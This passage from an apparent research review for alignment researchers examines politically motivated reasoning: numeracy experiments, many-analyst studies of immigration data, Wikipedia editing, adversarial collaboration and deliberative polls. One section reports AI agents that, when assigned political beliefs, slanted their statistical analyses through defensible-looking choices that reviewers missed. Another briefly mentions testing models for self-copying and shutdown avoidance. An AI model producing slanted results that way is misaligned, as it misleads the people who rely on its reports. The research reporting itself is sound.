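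This would support part of the original claim, but there are several reasons for caution. Yu and Opfer hadn't planned the analysis by prior attitude, and they registered their main plan only after analyzing data from 429 participants. The same pattern appeared for the skin cream, which has no connection to political identity. Averaged across all levels of numeracy, people did about as well on the gun question when the data agreed with their views (50%) as when it didn't (52%), so there was no overall bias for numeracy to magnify. Some participants may also have answered carelessly, since 57% of those asked about the cream leaned toward expecting it to make rashes worse, which is an unusual expectation.

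In a British experiment, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, showed each participant two invented studies, one in which stricter regulations reduced carbon emissions and one in which they increased emissions. Anyone who said that regulations worked in both cases had misread one of the studies. In samples of 556 and 1,198 people, those who favored strict regulations tended to err in favor of regulations, and those who opposed them tended to err in the other direction. Numeracy didn't change how strongly people's attitudes predicted their readings, but numerate people were better at noticing that the studies disagreed.

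The bias also doesn't seem to be mainly on one side. In 2022, Guay and Johnston reported little evidence that conservatives are more prone to politically motivated reasoning than liberals, and the result held up when Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues rechecked the study in 2023. The alignment field has few conservatives, so it matters that a mostly progressive team can't assume its politics protect it from this bias.

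### Money and easier tables

If people give partisan answers because they don't care about being right, paying them for accuracy should make their answers more accurate. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) tested this with 3,050 Americans in May 2021, in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*. Participants used a table to judge whether mask mandates increased or reduced Covid cases, and about two-thirds were promised a dollar for the right answer before they saw the table.

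The dollar made no difference to accuracy, which was about 42% in both groups, because payment doesn't teach people how to compare two ratios if they don't already know. The bias toward welcome answers shrank slightly with payment, from 15 points to 9 among more numerate people and from 4 points to about zero among less numerate people, but Chung and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the explanation.

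Chung and colleagues also looked at each political camp separately, an analysis they hadn't planned. Payment seemed to reduce the bias among conservatives by 24 to 30 points but increase it by 15 points among more numerate liberals. They report that a 2018 study of concealed handguns by Khanna and Sood found roughly the reverse, with payment reducing the bias among opponents of concealed carry but not among supporters. Chung and colleagues suggest that money may affect each side differently depending on the issue. It is also quite possible that at least one of the patterns is noise.

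They also found that the bias appeared only when participants took the numeracy test after seeing the table. But when Stagnaro and colleagues gave the test first, they still found a bias of 9.3 points, so even if doing a few sums puts people in a more careful mood, it does not reliably remove the bias.

Making the table easier to read has worked better than paying people. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United Kingdom with about 1,000 people each. In the political version, participants judged whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or reduced support for Islamic extremism. Participants saw the same table twice, with some help the second time. The researchers compared people who scored unusually high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers traditional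 values and respect for authority, with people who scored unusually low.

In the first experiment, the help was a short text that worked through the whole calculation and gave the percentages. It reduced the bias only slightly, probably because many people didn't read it carefully. In the second experiment, the researchers simply put the percentages in the table next to the original numbers. The share of people who got the political question right changed like this:

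| Group | Table | Right answer suits their outlook | Right answer doesn't suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | Original | 64% | 31% |
| High authoritarianism | With percentages | 64% | 62% |
| Low authoritarianism | Original | 66% | 47% |
| Low authoritarianism | With percentages | 87% | 74% |

For people with high scores, the bias fell from 33 points to 2. The experiment had no group that saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. But practice alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because people in the first experiment also saw their table twice and stayed biased.

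Other ways of simplifying the problem have had less effect on bias. Yu and Opfer showed the data on number lines, which raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, but helped about as much with the skin cream problem as with the gun problem. Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which rounder numbers and clearer differences led to fewer mistakes but barely reduced the bias. Removing the calculation altogether seems to help most, because it leaves people much less room to reach the answer they expected.

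### Different beliefs without a motive

All these studies face the objection that people may give biased answers without wanting to believe them. People who start with different beliefs can honestly interpret the same evidence differently.

Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that a study of gun bans would find that they reduce crime, while Ben thinks there is only a 20% chance. Both see a table in which the ban increased crime. They do the arithmetic in their heads and reach the correct result, but each knows that their mental arithmetic on such problems is right only 60% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then tells them how likely it is that the table really shows an increase:

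Ann: (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%

Ben: (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 86%

Ann concludes that she probably made a mistake and answers that the ban reduced crime. Ben trusts his result and answers correctly. An experimenter would count Ann as biased, although she doesn't care which answer is right and used the same rule as Ben.

The example also fits the results with percentages. If Ann can read the answer directly from the table and is 99% sure she has read it correctly, her estimate rises from 27% to about 96%, and she gives the same answer as Ben. We therefore can't tell from Gustafsson and colleagues' second experiment whether people's reasoning was motivated, because a clearer table should reduce the bias under both explanations.

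Ordinary expectations seem to have affected answers even in the original experiment. Kahan and colleagues were surprised to find that people of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to get the gun question right when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when the data showed a decrease. They suggested that many people in both parties expected a ban to fail. This effect is unrelated to party, yet it is about as large as the partisan gap they reported for less numerate people. The selective checking they found among numerate partisans could also be innocent, since a careful person has good reason to double-check a surprising result.

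Gustafsson and colleagues reply that the answers are irrational either way, because participants were asked what the numbers show, not what is true about the world. That is a good objection to someone who ignores the table, but not to Ann, who is trying to work out what the numbers show and doubts her arithmetic. They also argue that people's prior beliefs are partly motivated, for example because people choose news that agrees with their views. That is plausible, but they didn't measure this in their experiments.

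The study by Stagnaro and colleagues does more to answer the objection because they also measured what people already believed about each topic. An answer that matched a person's prior belief raised accuracy by about 6 points. Accounting for this only reduced the effect of an answer that suited the person's politics from 9.3 points to 8.1.

This is decent evidence that something besides prior belief is involved, but it isn't conclusive. A survey question measures a belief only roughly, and political identity may capture some of what the question misses. Ann's example suggests another test. If bias came only from people doubting their arithmetic, it should shrink as their arithmetic improves, because someone whose arithmetic is right 90% of the time should trust the result even if they expected a different one. The bias didn't shrink with numeracy across the five topics, which counts somewhat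 against the innocent explanation, although it may have shrunk on gun control taken alone.

If people knew the right answer but deliberately gave the partisan one, a dollar should have persuaded some of them to stop. Chung and colleagues saw no general improvement, which suggests that most people weren't simply showing support for their side. But payment is a limited test, because it can't distinguish Ann from someone who had sincerely talked themselves into the welcome answer. Neither would change their answer for a dollar.

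The cleanest design would use a subject on which nobody has an opinion. Researchers could invent a rule about irrigation, tell half the participants that Democrats support it and the other half that Republicans do, and show everyone the same table of crop yields. Prior beliefs about irrigation would be the same in both groups on average, so any partisan gap would have to come from the labels. Some participants might still treat their party's support as evidence that the rule works, so before showing the table, researchers would also need to ask participants what they expect it to show.

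### Judges, lawyers and law students

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar puzzle. Alignment researchers interpret data for a living, so evidence about professionals could be more relevant to them.

The best such evidence concerns lawyers. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, Kahan explains that an earlier experiment found cultural bias among ordinary citizens acting as jurors, which raised the question of whether judges would be biased too. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to solve problems about how to interpret a statute. They varied politically charged details that shouldn't have affected the answer.

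In one problem, participants decided whether an officer had broken a law by alerting a family-counseling center, which was pro-choice in one version and anti-abortion in the other. Kahan's team grouped participants by cultural values instead of party. When the center was pro-choice, 52% of members of the public with egalitarian and individualist values said the officer had broken the law, as did 53% of those with hierarchical and communitarian values. When the center was anti-abortion, the two groups diverged, and 60% of the egalitarian individualists said so.

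Across the legal problems, neither the judges' nor the lawyers' answers varied with their cultural values. The law students' answers did, only somewhat less than the public's. The researchers attribute the difference to professional judgment, which they think legal training and experience develop. In their view, experienced lawyers learn to notice the legally relevant features of a case and ignore the rest.

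That explanation is plausible, but the study compared different people at different stages of a career rather than following students as they became lawyers. People who can't separate the law from their own values may be more likely to leave the profession, or may never become judges. Judges also know that people expect them to be neutral, and may be especially careful when researchers are watching.

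The protection didn't extend to contested public issues, on which the judges were divided along cultural lines just as the public was. So their training helped them with a particular kind of task rather than making them neutral people. They had practiced that kind of task for years, and their profession has shared methods for it and a fairly clear idea of a good answer.

Alignment researchers probably have similar protection when they interpret experiments. Someone who regularly compares error rates won't be misled by the raw counts 223 and 107, because they will calculate the percentages out of habit. Specifying values is much less like interpreting a statute. No court of appeal corrects bad instructions for raters, and the field has no settled method for deciding how much weight a chatbot should give a parent's wishes. A researcher working on such a question may reason more like a judge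 forming an opinion about climate change than like a judge interpreting a statute.

Both critics and defenders of avoiding politics can use this study. Critics can point out that lawyers learn neutrality by studying abortion, guns and elections from the beginning and arguing about them under strict rules. Defenders can reply that those rules exclude most of what people normally mean by talking politics. For example, a court wouldn't be persuaded by a lawyer who said the other side's position was typical of Republicans. The comparison between students and lawyers also suggests that such skills take a long time to develop, much longer than it takes to read the thirteen posts LessWrong lists as preparation for discussing politics.

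### What carries over to alignment

The experiments measure whether people get facts right, which limits what they can show about value specification, since that is largely about choices that data can't settle. There is no correct weight for a chatbot to give to equality or patriotism, so there is no correct answer to compare a researcher's with.

However, decisions about values often depend on factual claims that people associate with a political party. A team that writes rules for questions about guns, immigration or transgender teenagers has to judge which claims the evidence supports and which sources to trust. If its members accept evidence more readily when they like its conclusion, the rules will lean in one direction even if nobody intended that. Their errors wouldn't cancel out if the members had similar politics, because most of them would err in the same direction.

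Kahan and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect alignment researchers to behave differently from voters. A voter loses nothing by being wrong about gun control, whereas a team that misreads the evidence may release a worse chatbot, and colleagues or customers may notice. But researchers also work closely with their colleagues and may depend on them for jobs, so disagreeing with the group could harm them more than it would harm most voters. We can't tell from the theory which pressure is stronger, and paying participants a dollar for the right answer doesn't reproduce either one well.

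Researchers could easily test this directly by telling alignment teams that a chatbot received 298 requests for jokes about Republican politicians and wrote 223 of them, and received 128 requests for jokes about Democrats and wrote 107. The chatbot refused 25% of the requests about Republicans and only 16% of those about Democrats, but a participant who compared only the number of jokes written might think it was picking on Republicans, because it wrote twice as many about them. Swapping the party names for half of the participants would show whether people who know these systems well check the arithmetic equally carefully whichever party seems to be the target. Asking them afterwards what the chatbot's policy should be would show whether the misreading affects their choice of values.

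### How much of the 2007 claim holds

The best-supported part of Yudkowsky's claim is that people are less accurate when the right answer is politically unwelcome. In the strongest American replication, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, which means that about nine in 100 people with the same politics would misread an unwelcome table but read a welcome one correctly. Some of those nine may be doing what Ann did, rather than defending their side. The bias was larger among the British participants with unusually strong views, and smaller or absent in some of the other experiments.

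His claim that scientific skill offers no protection is about half right. Skill usually doesn't remove the bias, but it makes people more accurate on political questions. In Gustafsson and colleagues' second experiment, highly numerate people got the political question right 75% of the time, compared with 46% for people with low numeracy. The highly numerate people got the skin cream question right 85% of the time, so politics seems to have lowered their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In the first experiment, the fall was about 20 points. Less numerate people were no less accurate on the political question, mainly because they did badly on both. A technical community is therefore likely to reason worse about politics than about its usual subjects, as the essay says, but still better than most people would.

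These results support the essay's advice about examples more than they support the taboo that grew out of it. Writers who only want to explain how to compare two ratios should use a skin cream as their example, because some readers will stop calculating if the example is about guns. But a skin cream example can't help someone who needs to know what a gun ban does. For that person, the most useful result is that the bias nearly disappeared in the most biased group when the researchers printed the percentages in the table.

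## Studies of researchers who disagree politically

In most of the numeracy experiments, participants got a finished table and had to read it correctly. Researchers usually have to build the table first by deciding what to measure, whom to include and which comparisons to make. Several choices may be reasonable, so a researcher's politics could influence the result without anyone making a mistake.

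### One question, 73 teams

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, coordinated 161 researchers in 73 teams, who all used the same survey data to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for government social programs. Some teams found a large negative effect and others a large positive one. Breznau and colleagues then coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained. They concluded that the researchers' own characteristics didn't explain it either.

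Breznau later helped write a paper that disputes this last conclusion. Before starting their analysis, participants had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used these answers to sort 71 of the teams into three groups:

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
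| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimated effect | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Average review score | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

A positive effect means that immigration increased support for social programs. The gap between anti- and pro-immigration teams is 0.033 in the raw averages, but 0.085 after adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size. The adjusted gap is enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

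The teams diverged when they designed their analyses. They could treat questions about jobs, health care and housing separately or combine them into one score, and they could measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the number of people arriving. They also had to decide which countries to include, whether to use the 2016 survey, and whether to use a method that allows for similarities among people in the same country and year. None of these five choices mattered much alone, but combinations of them did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that tended to give the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that tended to give the highest. Borjas and Breznau calculate that the five choices account for 68% of the adjusted gap (0.058 of 0.085), or 54% with a different measure of each team's politics.

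They also explain why the 2022 study missed this. It tested for an effect of ideology while holding the design choices constant, which hides any effect that works through those choices. Similarly, if late drivers crash because they speed, comparing them with punctual drivers traveling at the same speed would wrongly suggest that being late doesn't cause accidents.

The review scores in the table came from other participants, who graded each design without seeing its results. They gave the moderate teams' designs the highest scores. This may mean that strong views lead to worse research, but Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that reviewers may just have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional one could be closer to the truth.

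### The dispute over the reanalysis

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. They object mainly to the adjustment for discipline, which compares teams that have a similar mix of sociologists, political scientists and so on. A team with a unique mix has nothing to be compared with, so it drops out of the calculation. Auspurg and Brüderl found that this had happened to four teams, whose 80 estimates went against the ideology hypothesis. When they put those teams back in, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

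Auspurg and Brüderl call this a coding error. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no such error and that their conclusions need no correction.

Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a fairly loose threshold for significance. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant effect in only three, all of which kept Borjas and Breznau's main choices. Whoever is right, the dispute illustrates the 2022 finding, because two pairs of researchers analyzed the same data on bias, made different choices, and reached opposite conclusions.

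The effect of ideology is best treated as unproven, because it depends heavily on how one adjusts for discipline and only nine teams were anti-immigration. A commenter on the blog post raised the more basic problem that it isn't obvious which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want. Some libertarians favor immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state.

### AI analysts with assigned beliefs

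Nobody recorded how the human teams arrived at their final designs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used AI agents instead, so they could observe this process. Every agent ran on the same model and got the same immigration data and the same instruction to analyze it rigorously. Their prompts differed only in a short paragraph telling each agent that it held either pro- or anti-immigration beliefs. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and picked one to report.

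The two groups' reported effects differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the gap that Miao and colleagues calculate for the human researchers. The groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap grew as they explored and again when they chose which analysis to report. In one case, two agents found almost the same negative effect and responded differently, each in a way that a competent statistician might. The anti-immigration agent treated the effect as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to control for them.

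Reviewers accepted most of the results. Miao and colleagues ran similar tests on three other questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and collected 160 reports in all. An AI reviewer passed 137 of them, with no significant difference between the opposing sides. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and 31 won majority approval.

These results don't show that people behave in the same way. An agent instructed to hold a belief may act on it more strongly than a person who holds it. Agents' behavior also changes quickly from one model to the next. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, found inconsistent behavior among newer models. On the immigration data, one model tried to limit its search but still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On minimum-wage data, another model used the same analysis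 throughout. But Miao and colleagues show that a series of defensible choices can produce a slanted result, and that a reviewer who sees only the final report will probably miss the slant.

### When reviewers like the conclusion

Reviewers may also be biased. Borjas and Breznau describe a classic experiment in which psychologists reviewed a paper about students who had occupied a campus building. The paper had two versions, which differed only in whether the activists or other students reported greater well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when the activists did. In a later experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the same design for an invented study more highly when the study's conclusion suited left-liberal views. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, found clear evidence of ideological bias in a randomized experiment on 2,425 economists in 19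 countries, along with a bias toward authority.

In a field where most people lean the same way politically, these biases won't cancel out, and weak papers with welcome conclusions will pass review more easily. Some psychologists think this has happened in the social sciences and contributed to the many published findings that other researchers could not replicate. That is plausible for politically charged findings, but small samples and weak statistics would produce unreliable results in a politically balanced field too. A paper's conclusion can also be true even if its reviewers were biased.

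The immigration study compared teams by which way they leaned politically, without testing whether teams whose members disagreed did better work. Heterodox Academy, an organization that campaigns for more diverse viewpoints in universities, reads the study as substantial evidence for politically mixed research teams, but the study doesn't really support that.

### Mixed groups on Wikipedia

The best large study of politically mixed groups looks at Wikipedia editors, many of whom aren't professional researchers. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) examined more than 230,000 articles about politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. They used the variance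 of these scores to measure how politically mixed an article's editors were. They measured quality with software that sorts articles into six grades and was trained on ratings by Wikipedia editors.

The measure of politics is rough. Shi and colleagues checked it with a survey and found a correlation of only 0.35 between the scores and the party people said they supported, based on the 28 American respondents they could use. The measure of quality is better, since the software assigns the right grade 63% of the time and is within one grade 91% of the time.

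Articles with more politically mixed editors tended to be better, even after accounting for length, number of edits, number of editors and the editors' experience. For articles about politics, a one-unit increase in the variance of editors' political scores multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6. One unit is the difference between a group that agrees completely and one split evenly between the two most extreme scores, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of 0.04 raises the odds by about 12% (18.6^0.04 ≈ 1.12). For social issues and science, the same calculation gives about 3%.

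The articles' discussion pages suggest how disagreement might help. Mixed groups argued more but were less abusive. They covered a narrower range of subjects with a more varied vocabulary, as one would expect from people who keep challenging each other's descriptions of the same few things. They also cited Wikipedia's rules more often, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and banning original research.

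Those rules apply to every article, so they can't fully explain why mixed groups wrote better ones. But they may explain why political disagreement improved articles instead of ruining them. Wikipedia has only one article on each topic, so editors can't settle an argument by writing separate versions. Administrators can also lock a page or ban someone who keeps vandalizing it. On a forum without such rules, political disagreement might lead to the same abuse without improving what people write.

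The study also can't show that mixing editors causes quality to improve. Shi and colleagues point out that people who choose to work with political opponents may be unusual, and that groups assigned at random might do no better than uniform ones. Good articles may also attract a wider range of editors. Some survey responses do support a causal explanation. One editor recalled a fierce dispute over a page related to homosexuality and admitted that it had left the article "in a better state". Balance seemed to matter, though, since conflict was more bitter and often ended in a ban when a lone editor took on a like-minded group.

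### How opponents can design a test together

Scientists who disagree usually publish attacks on each other's work, as in the dispute over the immigration teams. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought this was mostly useless, because hardly anyone admits a mistake. *Adversarial Collaborations* quotes his view that "controversy is a waste of effort", but its author strongly disagrees. The immigration dispute supports both views, since neither side conceded anything but readers learned about the four missing teams.

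Kahneman preferred adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who expect opposite results design a study together. He coined the term, according to Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*. A full version goes roughly like this:

1. The opponents agree on exactly what they disagree about.
2. They design a test that both sides accept as fair.
3. They write down in advance which results would count against each side.
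4. Someone with no stake in the dispute analyzes the data.
5. They publish the results together, along with any disagreement that remains.

In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) applied most of these steps to a dispute about politics. Some psychologists think conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals, some think neither side is more rigid, and others think people at both extremes are the most rigid. The team included people who had published in favor of each view.

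They began by listing 44 ways that researchers had measured rigidity, then removed every measure that any of them considered flawed or biased. This left only one, how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They next tested political statements on about 2,000 Americans to find pairs that were fair to both sides. One pair said that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and that state economies do better under Republican governors. They also picked sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. They had all the data analyzed by a colleague who had not taken a side in the dispute or helped design the study.

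Across two studies with 6,181 participants, conservatives changed their minds less than liberals, and people at the extremes less than moderates, but the differences were tiny. On a scale from −100 to 100, someone one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less toward the evidence.

Everyone on the team accepted those numbers, and they jointly concluded that such a weak link had doubtful practical value. But they acknowledged that some researchers could still say conservatives were more rigid, as predicted, while others could say that such a small difference was practically no difference. The team had deliberately skipped the third step because they thought any cutoff would be arbitrary. They were right, but even an arbitrary cutoff would have made it much harder for both sides to claim support afterwards.

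The collaboration was a modest success because it replaced a vague dispute about character with an agreed estimate, though only for the one measure that survived. Researchers on both sides could still keep their views, which would not have surprised Kahneman, who said in *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds."

### Eight weeks on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were skeptical of the risk, including nine superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The other 11 were experts worried about AI, recruited through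 the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and talking online and on video calls. The typical skeptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. The median forecasts barely converged:

| | Before | After | Median hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 |
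| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 31 |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% is weak evidence of persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether an organization that tests AI models would find one able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

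The project was more useful for showing where the groups disagreed. Both thought that AI would very probably outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

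Both groups said they would learn a lot from finding out whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people trust their peers' judgment, though pressure to conform could also play a part. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned group relied on longer arguments because anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another reader thought this was probably right but added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader also suspected bias on the concerned side, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

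The dispute was about a probability rather than a value, and it wasn't partisan. If capable people can spend weeks on such a question and hardly change their estimates, a team specifying a chatbot's values shouldn't expect to agree through discussion on how much weight to give a parent's authority. It can more reasonably hope to find out what its members disagree about.

### Finding an opponent in alignment

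Alignment researchers make choices much like those of the immigration teams. To test whether a chatbot is politically fair, for example, they have to choose the questions, the raters and a definition of fairness. If the researchers and their reviewers have similar politics, each choice may look sensible to all of them even if the overall result is slanted.

Some of the remedies don't require a team to discuss politics. The team can commit to its methods before seeing any results, or run many versions of its test and report them all. But someone still has to decide which versions are reasonable, and a person with different politics may well suggest one that nobody had considered.

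Adversarial collaboration would be harder to combine with avoiding politics. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a chatbot treats conservative users worse. They could write 2,000 pairs of requests that differ only in the user's apparent politics, and throw out any pair that either of them thinks is unfair. They could agree in advance that a difference in refusal rates of less than two percentage points would count against the critic, and one of more than five points against the chatbot's defender. A third person could then run the test. This would settle a factual question, but not which requests the chatbot ought to refuse.

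To set this up, the researchers would first have to know that they disagree. Borjas and Breznau suspect that some participants in the immigration study hid anti-immigration views, even though only the organizers would see their answers. A conservative in a community that avoids politics has even less reason to speak up. Surveys of alignment researchers have found very few conservatives, so many teams would have to look outside the field for a conservative. They should probably recruit more than one, given what tended to happen to lone dissenters on Wikipedia, and expect to pay for a couple of weeks of each person's time.

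## Experiments on structured deliberation among political opponents

Adversarial collaboration suits small groups of specialists who disagree about a fact. Most political disagreements involve far more people and are partly about what ought to happen, so no test can settle them. Political scientists have tried structured deliberation, or discussion under set rules, for these disagreements. If it works, a community that avoids politics could use it instead of staying silent or allowing argument without rules.

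### How a deliberative poll works

The deliberative poll is one of the best-studied formats. Its purpose is to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. A polling organization recruits a random sample of the public.
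2. Everyone in the sample fills in a questionnaire before seeing any material.
3. A committee of people with different views checks the briefing material, which gives arguments for and against each proposal.
4. The participants travel to one place, where the organizers assign them at random to small groups. A moderator makes sure each group covers the arguments on both sides, and gives no hint of a personal opinion.
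5. Each group agrees on questions, which its members put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
6. The participants fill in the same questionnaire again, in private.
7. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without getting the briefing or joining a discussion. This shows how much opinions would have changed anyway.

The groups don't take a show of hands or try to reach a consensus. After a weekend together, people might vote with their new acquaintances just to be agreeable, so the organizers never make them reveal their conclusions.

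Fishkin and colleagues had two reasons to think structured deliberation would reduce motivated reasoning. Psychologists have found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgments to others. Many partisans may also have formed their opinions after hearing only one side's arguments. If so, hearing the other side's arguments should bring the parties closer together.

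### America in One Room

In September 2019, the researchers brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. Another 844 people served as the control group. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, the environment, health care and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor), and the researchers concentrated on the 26 that divided the parties most sharply. These are the average ratings for six of them:

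| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Enroll everyone in a more generous Medicare | 7.4 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
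| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |

Republicans moved furthest on immigration. Before the weekend, 79% of them wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States, and afterwards 40% did. On the economy it was mostly Democrats who changed their minds. Their support fell from 62% to 21% for the savings bond and from 82% to 59% for a $15 minimum wage. Many had come to worry about the national debt, or about imposing one wage on places with very different economies.

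The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The researchers found a significant effect on 20 when they compared the participants with the control group. But by their count, only one of the two parties moderated on 21 of the 26. On refugees, for example, Democrats moved away from the Republican position, and the gap shrank only because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

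Participants also rated each party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed. Both averages were still low, but the increases were large for one weekend. Ratings rose most among partisans with the most extreme opinions. Among the ten Republicans who had given the most extreme answer on at least 16 of the 26 proposals, the average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. This group is tiny, and a rating of 5 has little room to fall, but the pattern was similar among Democrats. Fishkin and colleagues explain the improved ratings with the contact hypothesis, a theory that members of hostile groups come to like each other if they meet as equals and cooperate on a shared task.

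Opinions moved left on four of the five issues and clearly right on the economy, so a conservative might suspect that the event pushed people to the left. However, more than 90% of participants, including more than 90% of Republicans, strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. These answers are good evidence against biased moderators, but weaker evidence about the briefing material, because participants would struggle to notice a missing argument.

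### What remained a year later

The changes in opinion mostly didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into one score from liberal to conservative. Ten months after the event, the scores had moved much of the way back, and the remaining change seemed to disappear in the comparison with the control group. The researchers reply that a deliberative poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defense if a government wants advice, but it is less reassuring for a community that wants its members to reason better about politics all year.

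Participants' interest in politics lasted longer. They followed the 2020 presidential campaign more closely than the control group did, were more likely to think their own opinions were worth hearing, and more often knew which party controlled each house of Congress. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 in the control group.

The researchers attribute the 24-point difference to a "civic awakening", but that is a suspiciously large effect for one weekend, especially as opinions on policy had mostly reverted. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics in Dallas may have differed from the comparison group to begin with. The researchers checked several such explanations and found that dropouts didn't account for the gap, and that both groups had started with similar attitudes toward people who disagreed with them. These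 checks help, but they can't rule out every relevant difference between the groups.

The researchers also treated a change in someone's opinions over the weekend as a sign of how deeply that person had deliberated. By this measure, a participant who listened carefully and thought hard but kept the same opinions would count as having hardly deliberated. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by the same team, reports on a larger experiment to test whether automated moderation could create more deliberative voters.

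### When discussion makes people more extreme

Discussion can also drive political camps apart. In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie gathered 63 Colorado citizens in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). Each group came from either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and had no moderator or briefing material. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

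Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded groups to move to a more extreme position after discussion. One common explanation is that members hear many new arguments for their side and few against it. Another is that they want the group's approval, so they adopt its opinion or a slightly stronger version of it. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that members' anonymous opinions also became more extreme and more uniform, which suggests that they were not just putting on a show for the group.

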